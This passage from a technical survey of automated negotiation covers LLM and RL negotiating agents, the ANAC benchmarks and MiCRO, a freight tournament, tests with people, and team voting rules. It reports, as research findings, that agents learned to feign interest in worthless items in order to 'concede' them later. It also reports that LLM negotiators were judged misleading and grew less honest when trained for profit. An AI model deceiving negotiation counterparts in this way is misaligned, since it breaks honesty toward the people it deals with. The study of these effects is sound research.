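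A third option is to practise against a varied pool of opponents. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda, 2026) uses one pool for ordinary practice and another of aggressive opponents to measure how easily others can exploit the agent. The method subtracts penalties for exploitability, collusion and harm to others from the agent's payoff. In a small version of poker, two models with about 4 billion parameters each learned to give the aggressive opponents no advantage, though a stronger opponent outside that pool might still gain one. In negotiation, the method produced the only positive relative advantage among the set-ups tested.

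Arumugam and colleagues also point out that such a penalty can fail unnoticed, because GRPO compares payoffs within a group and a penalty that is the same for every negotiation in the group cancels out. If two negotiations earn 2 and 4, subtracting 1 from both leaves them just as far from their average. They conclude that each negotiation needs its own penalty. However, their printed algorithm subtracts one shared penalty from all of them and then compares them round by round, so the penalty would still cancel out. Anyone reusing the method should calculate a separate penalty for each negotiation.

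### Planning a conversation with rollouts

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, introduced reinforcement learning and planning to negotiation in free text. They collected 5,808 dialogues between people playing the item-division game that Li, Lanctot and colleagues later used. Their recurrent network condensed each conversation into 128 numbers and learned to predict both speakers' words, so it could write its own messages and simulate the other person's.

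Before each message, their planning agent did the following:

1. Generate 10 candidate messages.
2. For each candidate, simulate 5 ways the rest of the conversation might go.
3. Score each simulated ending by the agent's points, multiplied by the probability the network gives to that division of the items.
4. Send the candidate with the highest average.

These dialogue rollouts resemble the rollouts in tree search, but the agent builds no tree. It also has no explicit belief about its partner's values. But because the network learned from people with many different values, its simulated replies can reflect what the conversation so far suggests about this partner's values. With only five simulations per message, each average has a standard error of about 1.3 points if the final scores have a standard deviation of 3, so the agent will often choose a message whose simulations were merely lucky.

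Lewis and colleagues also trained the network by reinforcement learning against a fixed copy of itself. When both copies learned, their language drifted away from English that people would use. The table gives average scores out of 10, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Agent | Score against the imitation agent | Score against people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
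| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Each addition helped against the imitation agent, which was also the simulated partner. Against people, the score rose only when rollouts were used alone. The agent with both additions averaged 8.0 points when it reached a deal, but it failed to reach one so often that it scored slightly lower overall than plain imitation. It tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, and many people preferred zero points to giving in. The simulated partner rarely reacted that way, so neither training nor planning could prepare the agent for it.

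The agents also learned to feign interest in items that were worthless to them so they could "concede" them later, although nobody had programmed them to do this. Lewis and colleagues suggested tree search as a next step but warned that a conversation has more possible continuations than a game such as Go.

### Does a language model hold a usable belief?

A language model can discuss what its opponent wants, but a planner needs probabilities. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (Cui and Lin, 2026) presents BOND, a system built to supply those probabilities. The work used recorded negotiations in which two people divided food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Each person ranked the three items privately, so the opponent had one of six possible types.

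The first version is called the "teacher". In it, an 8-billion-parameter language model scores how well the conversation fits each ranking, and a separate module turns the scores into probabilities. A planner then sorts all possible divisions by the agent's utility plus the opponent's expected utility. Cui and Lin next trained a "student" of the same size to write out the probabilities and its next move in a single step.

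They measured beliefs by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the six probabilities and the truth, where 0 is perfect. A belief of 0.5 in the true ranking and 0.1 in each of the others scores 0.05, and equal probabilities score 0.139. The teacher averaged 0.085 and the student 0.114. A 70-billion-parameter model given only instructions scored 0.194, worse than equal probabilities. Estimating its probabilities from five sampled answers explains at most about 0.03 of that score, so the beliefs themselves were poor.

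The student's moves hardly depended on its stated belief. When Cui and Lin replaced the belief with the true ranking before the student chose its move, the move changed on 1.5% of turns; with a wrong ranking, it changed on 1.8%. On 181 turns that called for a decision, the student followed the plan its belief implied only 42% of the time, whether or not the belief was right. The training had taught it to report beliefs and choose moves as two nearly separate skills.

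Even for the teacher, using the belief helped little on the measures used. Its planner matched people's decisions to accept or refuse slightly better when it used equal probabilities instead of the inferred ones. But the test only replayed old conversations and checked whether the system chose what the person had chosen. A good negotiator may choose differently, and the test did not measure what anyone would have earned.

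Cui and Lin also tried ordinary Bayesian updating, in which the model rates only the newest message and the module multiplies the previous belief by the result. The best version scored 0.176, again worse than assigning every type equal probability. The model could judge a whole conversation but could not give reliable probabilities for single messages, which a POMDP planner needs to predict how each type would reply to an offer.

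Language models, at least older ones, are also weak at gathering information, and an agent that rarely asks questions can learn only from what its opponent volunteers. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people with four small OpenAI models and found that listening and probing for the other side's needs made up 30% of human strategies but less than 5% of the models'.

### From belief to offer

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave language models the information that an opponent model is supposed to infer. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. The table gives average utilities, where 0 is the party's reservation value and 1 is its ideal deal.

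| Who has the summary | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller helped the buyer. In its written reasoning, the seller often identified the buyer's priorities correctly, and it then moved its offers towards them without asking for much in return. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

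Cosentino and colleagues then required the agents to write a plan before each offer, stating what they would give up and what they wanted for it. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. Each plan looked sensible on its own, but it covered only a single exchange and left out how the other side would respond. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about planning several moves ahead, which Cosentino and colleagues recommend but did not test.

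Miceli-Barone and colleagues found a similar pattern when five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, negotiated over cheap groceries against copies of themselves without further training. With all five, the side that knew only its own price limit got more of the gain from trade than the side that knew both limits, although theory predicts that the informed side will capture most of it. When only the seller knew both limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyers took 70% of the gain and GPT-5.5 buyers took 59%.

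The opening offers help explain this. Uninformed agents opened near the most favourable limit they considered possible for the opponent, which was beyond the opponent's true limit about two-thirds of the time. Informed agents opened more modestly and conceded more, perhaps because they knew a deal was possible. An informed planner would have held firm and waited for the other side to concede. Qwen3-8B did not show the effect before training, so it may depend on the model.

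The informed agents did try to mislead. A language model judge scored their honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete openness), where 1 means misleading but technically true. Training for profit lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 0.35 points as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller, although honesty was not part of the reward. An opponent model that takes messages at face value would therefore do badly against such agents. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) instead studies a neutral model that talks to both sides and infers their interests without bargaining for either.

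### Comparing offers with an equilibrium

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested nine models in a supply-chain game with a known perfect Bayesian equilibrium. A seller that makes a product for 30 per unit negotiates a quantity and a total payment with a shop that resells it for 60 per unit. The shop knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, while the seller considers both equally likely. Every other number, including both discount factors, is common knowledge.

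In equilibrium, a seller who moves first makes an offer that a high-demand shop accepts and a low-demand shop counters, much as the seller in the two-price example asks 100 first. Agreement takes an average of 1.25 rounds in equilibrium across all the conditions, but the language models took 2.98. Their sellers' opening offers averaged 60.5 units, almost exactly midway between the two types. An order for 60 units suits neither shop, so they made the same mistake as the buyer in Zeng and Sycara's example, who proposed the average of two possible limits.

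The models reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations and achieved 95.4% of the possible gain before discounting. After discounting for delay, they kept 66.2%, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. They also took too little account of the discount factors. When the shop was far less patient than the seller, it should have received about 13% of the gain but got 40%. When the seller was the impatient one, the shop should have received about 91% but got 71%.

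Departing from equilibrium isn't always an error, since accepting an even split may be sensible if the other side also leans towards one. But the delay left both sides worse off. The division also depended heavily on the partner. Shops played by Qwen3-Max took 91% of the gain from sellers played by the same model, but as a seller against other companies' leading models, Qwen3-Max kept only 27%. We can't tell from self-play alone whether the buyer was strong or the seller was weak.

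More reasoning fixed only some of the problems. In self-play, the two models that did not reason step by step accepted loss-making contracts in 36% and 20% of negotiations, while the three most capable models never did. When those three negotiated with one another, 3 of 1,440 negotiations ended in a loss-making contract, each time with Qwen3-Max as the seller. When Liang and Xu let GPT-5.2 reason for longer, it reached agreement sooner, but the total gain before discounting and the way it was divided stayed about the same.

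### What training changes in a language model

Bergemann and colleagues first ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025. Buyers and sellers had private price limits, and in a third of the negotiations, no price was acceptable to both. Agents could send messages, but only a separate command made an offer binding, so a program could score every outcome.

OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost and then gave up an average of 55% of its remaining margin each round. If its cost was 100, it would ask for roughly 304, then 192, then 141. It reached a deal in 95.6% of the negotiations where one was possible, and captured 77% of the gain when it did. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and had the smallest share of the gain, 24%, and the lowest deal rate, 86%.

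Bergemann and colleagues interpret o3 as discovering how much each buyer will pay. The prices did differ between buyers, but they would also differ if o3 followed a fixed concession schedule and some buyers accepted earlier than others. To show that o3 was using a belief about the buyer, one would have to change the evidence about that buyer and see whether o3's next offer changed.

They then trained two smaller models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the first stage, the models imitated negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself. In the second, they practised against GPT-4.1 using GRPO. The table shows how the 8-billion-parameter model did as a buyer against GPT-4.1 when a deal was possible. The last column is the product of the other two, so failures count as zero.

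| Stage | Share of the gain in deals | Deal rate | Share counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.4% | 53.5% | 12% |
| After imitation | 40.8% | 69.8% | 28% |
| After reinforcement learning | 20.4% | 69.8% | 14% |

Imitation helped this buyer in both respects, but reinforcement learning then undid most of the benefit. For most of the other combinations of model, role and opponent, imitation raised the share but lowered the deal rate. It cut the 14-billion-parameter seller's deal rate from 97% to 49%. Reinforcement learning then raised that rate to 99% but left the seller's share about as low as before training.

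Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward. Walking away always earned a utility reward of zero, while a deal might earn more, so training favoured closing deals. This explanation fits the larger seller, but it can't fully account for the smaller buyer, whose average utility reward roughly halved. Unless the extra rewards for valid commands and consistent offers made up for that loss, training failed to increase the total reward it was meant to maximise.

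The reward had a clearer flaw when no good deal existed, because a seller that sold below cost received zero for utility, the same as one that walked away. After imitation, the smaller model made such sales to GPT-4.1 in 0.5% of these negotiations. After reinforcement learning, it did so in 4%, and in 6.5% against o3-mini, which it had not faced in training. Bergemann and colleagues suggest adding an explicit penalty. Using the seller's actual payoff would also work, since a sale at €20 below cost would earn −20 and walking away would earn 0.

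## Testing whether the model improves negotiation

A negotiating agent with an opponent model can beat its rivals for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a better rule for when to accept an offer. To test whether the model helps, a researcher has to change only the model.

### Three versions of one agent

This kind of test is usually called an ablation. The researcher runs three versions of the agent on the same scenarios and against the same opponents: the full agent, one without the opponent model, and one that knows the opponent's true type from the start. The model's contribution is how much better the full agent performs than the version without it. Comparing the full agent with the informed version shows how much the agent could still gain from inferring the opponent's type more accurately.

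In the two-price example, a seller without an opponent model might always ask 100 and then 60. The table compares its average earnings with those of a planner that has the right probabilities and a seller that knows each buyer's limit.

| Seller | Half of the buyers can pay 100 | One buyer in ten can pay 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always asks 100, then 60 | 77 | 58.6 |
| Planner | 77 | 60 |
| Knows each buyer's limit | 80 | 64 |

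With the first mix of buyers, the planner chooses the same prices as the fixed schedule, so a test would show no gain from the model. With the other mix, the model adds 1.4. Even perfect knowledge would add only 3 or 4 more, so improving the inference would help little.

An agent given information about its opponent doesn't always do best. In Cosentino and colleagues' car-sale negotiations, sellers that received a summary of the buyer's priorities earned less than sellers without one. In such a case, the problem is how the agent turns its beliefs into offers, and a more accurate model of the opponent would not fix it.

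Baarslag divides a negotiating agent into separate components for bidding, learning about the opponent and accepting offers. A researcher can then replace one component and keep the other two.

### What to measure

Lin and Kraus, in *Automated Negotiations*, point out that there is no single criterion for a good negotiator. An agent might earn the most for itself, produce the largest combined payoff or reach the most deals, and these aims can conflict. A test should therefore report several measures separately:

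- **Own utility**, averaged over all negotiations, with each failure counted at the reservation value.
- **Agreement rate**, preferably as a share of the negotiations in which a mutually acceptable deal existed.
- **Joint gain**, such as the sum or product of the parties' utilities, or the distance from the nearest Pareto-efficient deal.
- **Belief accuracy**, such as the Brier score, at several points in the negotiation, because an accurate belief at the deadline comes too late.
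- **Computing time** per offer. When the deadline is a clock time, a slow agent also makes fewer offers.

An average that leaves out failed negotiations makes stubborn agents look better than they are, as it did with MoCaNA. Belief accuracy alone doesn't show that a model improves negotiation either. Pucha and Paruchuri's agent could recognise some personality types, but there was no evidence that this improved its deals.

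The tests should include opponents and scenarios the agent did not train on. Each pair of agents should also play every scenario twice, swapping roles the second time, in case the scenario favours one side.

Small improvements take many negotiations to detect. If the difference in utility between two versions has a standard deviation of 0.25 across scenarios, a researcher needs about 540 scenarios for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.03. Comparing many agents also makes false positives more likely. Nine agents form 36 pairs, and if all nine were equally good, 36 independent tests at the 5% level would have an 84% chance of producing at least one false difference. The Holm-Bonferroni procedure keeps that chance below 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

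### The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition

The field's main shared test is the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which has run since 2010. Teams submit programs that negotiate with one another under a deadline, without seeing each other's preferences, and the organisers have usually ranked them by average utility. Many editions ran on Genius, a Java platform. The 2022 edition used its successor, GeniusWeb, and the newer framework NegMAS can also run Genius agents.

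The first three editions had two parties and additive utilities. The 2014 edition had nonlinear utilities and around $10^{30}$ possible deals. The editions from 2015 to 2018 had three parties, and in 2019 and 2020 the agents knew only part of their own preferences. But researchers kept using the simple two-party scenarios as their default test.

De Jonge (2022), in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains*, argues that these scenarios are too easy. His evidence is MiCRO, a strategy with no opponent model, no learning and no parameters to tune. It works as follows:

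1. Before the negotiation, list every possible deal from best to worst for yourself.
2. If the opponent has made at least as many different offers as you have, propose the next deal on the list. Otherwise, repeat one of your earlier offers at random.
3. Accept any offer at least as good as the worst one you would currently propose.
4. Never propose or accept anything below your reservation value.

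Suppose the workshop and the seller in the machine example both use MiCRO. The workshop opens with €8,000 and two weeks, and the seller with €10,000 and six weeks. The workshop then moves to €9,000 and two weeks, and the seller to €10,000 and two weeks. The seller's new offer is also the next deal on the workshop's list, so the workshop accepts it. They reach the deal with the highest Nash product without knowing anything about each other's weights.

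De Jonge tested MiCRO against the top three or four agents from each of four editions. The table shows average utilities, both including and excluding negotiations in which an agent faced a copy of itself.

| Edition | MiCRO, with copies | Best rival, with copies | MiCRO, without copies | Best rival, without copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.689 | 0.66 | 0.663 | 0.66 |
| 2013 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
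| 2018 | 0.667 | 0.654 | 0.641 | 0.636 |
| 2019 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

None of these agents finished ahead of MiCRO, a strategy that fits into four short rules. However, MiCRO only tied for first place against the 2019 agents, and against the 2012 agents when matches between copies of the same agent were excluded. The 2018 and 2019 agents were also built for different rules from those of the test, which had two parties who each fully knew their own preferences.

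De Jonge also treated the choice of agent as a game between two users. In all four tests, if one user chose MiCRO, the other could do no better than to choose MiCRO too. In the test with the 2018 agents, the same was true of Beta One, but two Beta One agents earned only 0.708 each, compared with 0.745 each for two MiCRO agents.

### Why MiCRO does well, and where it would not

Two MiCRO agents move down their lists at the same speed until some deal is acceptable to both. De Jonge calls the lowest utilities they may have to accept at that point their balance values. He proves that if a Pareto-efficient deal ranks equally high on both lists, its utilities equal the balance values. In 29 of the 35 scenarios from ANAC 2012 and 2013, the balance values were within 0.1 of the utilities of the deal with the highest Nash product, and in 20 they were within 0.05. He sees no obvious reason why they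 should be so close.

He also proves that MiCRO never ends up below its balance value against a consistent opponent. A consistent opponent doesn't ask for less than it has already refused without first trying to get the refused offer back, and it doesn't reject a deal at least as good as one it has proposed. According to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, de Jonge later proved that MiCRO is optimal among consistent strategies under conditions that ANAC scenarios typically meet.

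A scenario where the symmetry fails is easy to construct. Suppose the possible prices are €8,000, €9,000, €9,600, €9,700, €9,800, €9,900 and €10,000, and each agent's utility changes linearly from 0 at its worst price to 1 at its best. Two MiCRO agents agree on €9,700, the fourth price from either end, which gives the buyer 0.15 and the seller 0.85. At €9,000 each would get 0.5. The buyer does badly because most of the available prices are high.

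MiCRO also needs enough time to make many offers. De Jonge's agents had three minutes, and two copies of MiCRO always agreed within 80 seconds, even with 390,625 possible deals. If each side could make only 20 offers, MiCRO would get through about 0.005% of its list of those deals. It could not build such a list for ANAC 2014, which had $10^{30}$ possible deals.

The experiments compared whole agents, so they don't show whether the losing agents would have done worse without their opponent models. De Jonge still considers opponent modelling essential, and he did not design MiCRO for practical use or for negotiating with people. He concludes that researchers should test new agents on harder scenarios, or at least compare them with MiCRO.

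The closest thing to a reply is the analysis of ANAC 2022 in *Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025), on which de Jonge also worked. The organisers generated a new random scenario for every negotiation, with roughly 200 to 10,000 possible deals and a 60-second deadline. Each agent met every other agent 50 times, knew its opponent's name and could save data between meetings. The organisers then erased the data and repeated the tournament with the preferences swapped.

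MiCRO finished ninth of 19. *ChargingBoul*, which classifies opponents by their bids, finished a very close second on individual utility. Renting concludes that agents that learned between negotiations clearly outperformed those that did not. Yet MiCRO again formed an equilibrium, so an agent playing MiCRO against MiCRO could not gain by switching to any other entrant's strategy. Both findings can hold because an average score counts weak and strong opponents equally, and learning agents can score highly against weak ones. Renting also concludes that ranking by average score isn't robust and that there is no clear alternative.

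MiCRO came second out of 15 in 2023. In 2025, *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* extended it to three or more parties. This version makes a new offer only if every other party has made or accepted at least as many different offers as it has. The paper tested it against the winners of three earlier three-party competitions.

| Agent | Average utility | Utility when a deal was reached | Agreement rate |
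|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.814 | 0.875 | 92.6% |
| AgreeableAgent2018 | 0.805 | 0.817 | 98.3% |
| PonPoko | 0.796 | 0.881 | 89.6% |
| Atlas3 | 0.758 | 0.765 | 99.0% |

A different agent leads on each measure, and MiCRO's lead in average utility may be due to chance. The best choice of agent also depended on the opponents. MiCRO earned the most of the four against two MiCRO agents, but the least against one MiCRO and one PonPoko.

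### A market in which agents compete for partners

In ANAC, a deal stands once the parties have agreed to it. In the November 2026 freight tournament by de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, agents competed for partners. Nine shippers and nine carriers bargained over prices in 81 simultaneous negotiations of up to 12 turns each. Each side had one copy of every agent design.

| Name | How it chooses offers |
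|---|---|
| R | Follows a fixed concession schedule |
| RV | As R, but weighs accepting against continuing, and concedes faster when its other negotiations look poor |
| IS | Searches one step ahead, using random guesses at the opponent's limit |
| OPT | Maximises expected payoff, estimating what the opponent will accept from its last offer |
| OPT2 | As OPT, but fits a trend to all of the opponent's offers |
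| ML | Imitates OPT2's offers |
| ML2 | As ML, with a learned rule for accepting |
| RL | Reinforcement learning in isolated negotiations |
| RL2 | Reinforcement learning with one or two rivals competing for the same partner |

Gale-Shapley matching then decided which agreed deals went ahead. Each shipper applies to the carrier that agreed to the lowest price. A carrier with several applicants keeps the one paying the most and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next-cheapest carrier. This repeats until every shipper either has a carrier or has none left to try. A carrier that negotiates high prices may therefore end up with no work.

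The balanced market had 400 rounds. In each scarcity condition, the experimenters removed two of the nine designs from one side and ran 12 rounds for each of the 36 pairs that could be removed. A carrier's payoff was the price minus a reference price for the route, or zero if the carrier had no match. The table gives each carrier's match rate and average payoff.

| Carrier | Balanced market | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
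|---|---|---|---|
| ML2 | 79%, $99 | 84%, $112 | 62%, $65 |
| RL | 62%, $90 | 84%, $142 | 16%, $41 |
| OPT2 | 80%, $84 | 91%, $114 | 69%, $64 |
| OPT | 79%, $80 | 87%, $79 | 76%, $75 |
| IS | 69%, $71 | 82%, $115 | 23%, $31 |
| ML | 89%, $46 | 94%, $61 | 86%, $60 |
| RL2 | 92%, $29 | 93%, $36 | 92%, $36 |
| RV | 92%, −$22 | 93%, $0 | 89%, −$40 |
| R | 93%, −$46 | 93%, −$19 | 94%, −$62 |

In the detailed results, OPT2 also tied for first in the balanced market, alongside the other three designs. When shippers were scarce, RL's match rate fell sharply, but its payoff only roughly halved because the few deals it still made were very profitable. RL2 matched almost six times as often as RL but earned slightly less.

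### The one-step search

IS is the closest of the nine to the planners described earlier. As a carrier, it draws $M = 24$ guesses $\theta^{(m)}$ at the shipper's limit, spread evenly between the shipper's last offer $\ell$ and $\ell + 1.5\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of prices on the route. For each of seven candidate prices $c$, it computes

$$\hat P(c) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[c \le \theta^{(m)}\big], \qquad \widehat{EU}(c) = \hat P(c)\,V_{\text{close}}(c) + \big(1-\hat P(c)\big)\,V_{\text{continue}}(c)$$

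The acceptance probability $\hat P(c)$ is the share of guesses at or above $c$. $V_{\text{close}}$ runs from 0 at the carrier's lowest permitted price to 1 at its target. $V_{\text{continue}}$ is the average of the scores of the shipper's offer and of $c$, reduced as time runs out and when the carrier's other negotiations look poor. IS proposes the best candidate, or accepts the shipper's offer if it scores at least as high.

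Suppose the carrier may charge between $1,850 and $2,150, $\sigma$ is $300, the shipper has offered $1,900 and half the time is left. If the other negotiations are going well, asking $2,000 has a 78% chance of acceptance and scores about 0.44. Asking $2,150 has only a 44% chance but scores 0.67, so IS asks for the maximum. The formula leaves out the chance that the shipper will choose a cheaper carrier, which helps explain why IS's match rate fell from 69% to 23% when shippers were scarce. Its payoff ranked fifth of nine in the balanced market, second when carriers were scarce and seventh when shippers were scarce.

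This doesn't test tree search, because De Avila-Armenta and colleagues considered a full search, with about 1,000 simulations per decision, impractical for the tournament. IS also redraws its guesses each turn from the latest offer alone instead of carrying a belief forward, so a shipper's earlier refusals have no effect on them.

### What the tournament can establish

In the balanced market, 27 of the 36 pairs of carriers differed significantly after the Holm-Bonferroni correction. Only 8 pairs of shippers did, and RL2 did worse in all 8. The simple schedule R had the second-highest average profit among shippers. When carriers were scarce, no two shippers differed significantly.

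De Avila-Armenta and colleagues attribute RL2's low profits to a mismatch between training and deployment. In training, the input describing the agent's other negotiations always had the same neutral value, so RL2 never learned to take them into account. The deployed program also fixed the input at that value. The researchers have not yet retrained RL2 to check this explanation.

The closest thing to an ablation is the comparison of OPT with OPT2, which has a more elaborate opponent model. OPT2 earned more than OPT when carriers were scarce, earned less when shippers were scarce, and tied with it in the balanced market. OPT2 also randomises its offers differently, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the opponent model. Both reinforcement learners had trained with five of the nine opponent designs, so not all the opponents were new.

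In a separate test, nine open language models, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, each competed with R, OPT2 and ML2 for 40 rounds in each role. Against OPT2 and ML2, they lost significantly in 32 of 36 comparisons and never won. Against R, they lost 10 of 18 and won 4, but two of those wins went to models that seldom found a partner and so avoided R's losses. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had the highest average profit of any shipper, though not by a significant margin. DeepSeek-R1 70B matched only 2.5% of the time because its replies usually exceeded a 90-second limit on the experimenters' hardware. All nine models come from families released in 2024 and early 2025 and used a single fixed prompt, so the results are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

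All the prices were synthetic, so the dollar amounts don't predict earnings in a real freight market. All four researchers work for Freight Technologies, which develops automated freight brokering and negotiation software, and they disclose this as a potential competing interest.

### Tests against people

Lin and Kraus argue that an agent meant to negotiate with people has to be tested with people, because other programs are not an adequate substitute. People don't reliably maximise expected utility, and they care about fairness and reciprocity. Their behaviour also depends on who they think they are facing. In one experiment that Lin and Kraus cite, people rejected unfair offers significantly more often when the offers came from other people than when they came from a computer. Experimenters therefore need to control what participants know about their partner.

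*Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) describes a good example of such a test, a study with hundreds of participants that compared SIGAL, the agent fitted to data from people, with equilibrium agents and people in the same game. Two players on a Colored Trails board first chose whether to reveal private information and then had two rounds to make a deal. The equilibrium agents followed perfect Bayesian equilibria. SIGAL predicted how people would reveal information, make offers and respond, and used these predictions in a decision tree.

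SIGAL performed best and the equilibrium agents worst. The equilibrium agents' first-round offers were so generous that people usually accepted them, but the agents gained little. In the last round, these agents made very selfish offers, most of which people rejected. SIGAL learned to make offers that were good for the other player without giving up much.

SIGAL differed from the equilibrium agents in both its opponent model and its way of choosing actions, so the study can't separate their effects. Comparing QOAgent with KBAgent comes closer to an ablation. QOAgent uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about a few opponent types, and it scored significantly higher than people in only one of the two roles in each scenario. KBAgent extends QOAgent with a general model of how people make and accept offers, based on a fairly small number of past negotiations. It scored higher than QOAgent and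 significantly higher than people in both roles. Kraus helped develop all of these agents.

When the developers let people write to KBAgent in free text instead of choosing from menus, its scores were relatively low, although its strategy had not changed. In chat, people tended to settle one issue at a time, while KBAgent kept proposing complete deals. The developers then built NegoChat, a version that could negotiate issue by issue. It reached significantly better deals for itself in less time, but its human partners did worse on average than KBAgent's.

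## How negotiating teams decide their offers

So far, each party has been a single agent, but a party can also be several people or programs, such as a couple buying a car or friends booking a holiday. *Tasks for Agent-Based Negotiation Teams* (Sanchez-Anguix, Julian and colleagues, 2016) defines a negotiation team as two or more interdependent agents that join as one party because they share interests in the negotiation.

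Friends who book a hotel together all want the trip to happen and prefer a lower price. But one may care mostly about the price and another about being able to cancel, and the hotel will give them all the same terms. They could tell a mediator everything they want and let it work out the best offer. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues object that many users want to keep their preferences private, and that team members could exaggerate to get more for themselves.

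Research on coalitions mostly asks which agents should group together and how they should divide what they earn. A negotiating team can't know in advance what it will earn, and some of what it negotiates can't be divided. Friends booking a hotel together, for example, can split the bill but not the location. Buyer coalitions, which form to get volume discounts, usually bargain only over price. The friends could also negotiate as separate parties, with the hotel as one more party, but a procedure that treats all parties equally could then favour the friends because they outnumber the hotel. If they negotiate as a team, they make one offer at a time, and the hotel need not know that it is dealing with a group.

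### A representative or a vote

*Studying the Impact of Negotiation Environments on Negotiation Teams' Performance* (Sánchez-Anguix, Julián and colleagues, 2016) compares four intra-team strategies, which are rules for jointly deciding what to offer and accept. In all four, members lower their target utility along the time-based curve described earlier. They agree on a deadline and a concession speed, but each has a private reservation value. The group first published most of its work on teams between 2011 and 2014 and reposted it in 2016.

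Suppose three friends bargain over a price of $210 to $700 each for a week, a cancellation fee of up to $150 and a payment date up to 30 days away. They all want a low price, a low fee and late payment. Their weights and targets come from three buyers in a worked example in *Reaching Unanimous Agreements within Agent-Based Negotiation Teams* (Sanchez-Anguix, Julian and colleagues, 2016).

| Friend | Price | Cancellation fee | Payment date | Target now | Target next round |
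|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Carla | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The simplest strategy is to let one member negotiate for everyone. The others reveal nothing, and the representative considers only its own utility, so the strategy guarantees the other members nothing. If Carla represents the group, she could offer $428 with the full cancellation fee and immediate payment. This offer is worth 0.50 to her, but only 0.39 to Anna and 0.17 to Ben.

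Similarity-based simple voting uses a mediator to run a vote in each round:

1. Each member anonymously proposes an offer that meets its own target. Among such offers, it picks one close to both the opponent's last offer and the team's last offer, in the hope that both sides will like it.
2. The mediator shows all the proposals to the members, who vote yes to each one that meets their own target.
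3. The mediator sends the proposal with the most votes and breaks ties at random.
4. When the opponent replies with an offer, the team accepts it if more than half of the members vote yes.

The table shows one possible set of proposals. The Borda scores in the last column belong to the next strategy.

| Proposal | Anna's utility | Ben's utility | Carla's utility | Yes votes | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
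| Anna: $406, $90 fee, pay in 6 days | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 2 | 5 |
| Ben: $700, no fee, pay in 30 days | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1 | 2 |
| Carla: $428, $150 fee, pay now | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |

Anna's proposal wins, although it leaves Ben well below his target. Members reveal only one proposal and a few votes per round. The strategy guarantees only that a plurality of members supports each offer the team makes and that a majority supports accepting an offer from the opponent. If all members vote only for their own proposals, the team's offer has the support of only one member. Some recent systems built on language models also start from competing drafts. In *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026), for example, sales agents on a three-member team each write a message for the team to debate.

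In similarity-based Borda voting, members rank the proposals instead of voting yes or no. With three proposals, each member gives 2 points to its favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last, which favours offers with broad support. The team accepts an opponent's offer only if every member agrees. Suppose the hotel offers $553 with no fee and payment in 30 days, which is worth 0.51 to Anna, 0.79 to Ben and 0.37 to Carla. The team would accept this under simple voting, because it meets Anna's and Ben's targets for the next round, but Carla can block it under Borda voting. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues call this "semi-unanimity", because the team can still send an offer that some members dislike, as it does here with Anna's proposal.

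### Building an offer that suits everyone

The full unanimity strategy gives the mediator a larger role. Before the negotiation, members privately tell it which issues don't matter to them. It then watches the opponent's early offers and assumes that the opponent cares least about the issues on which it concedes most. The mediator settles those issues first, so that members can reach their targets while the opponent gives up little that it values.

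Suppose the mediator takes the issues in this order: payment date, cancellation fee, price. For each issue, it asks the members who have not yet reached their targets what value they need, then picks the most favourable value requested.

1. Anna and Ben ask to pay as late as possible. Carla doesn't care about the date, so she takes no part. The mediator sets payment in 30 days.
2. All three still need more, and each asks for no cancellation fee. Ben now has 0.70 and drops out.
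3. Anna needs a price of $560 or less and Carla needs $482 or less, so the mediator sets $482.

The finished offer is worth 0.61 to Anna, 0.83 to Ben and 0.50 to Carla, so it meets all three targets. If everyone had reached their targets before the last issue was set, the mediator would have set the remaining issues to suit the hotel.

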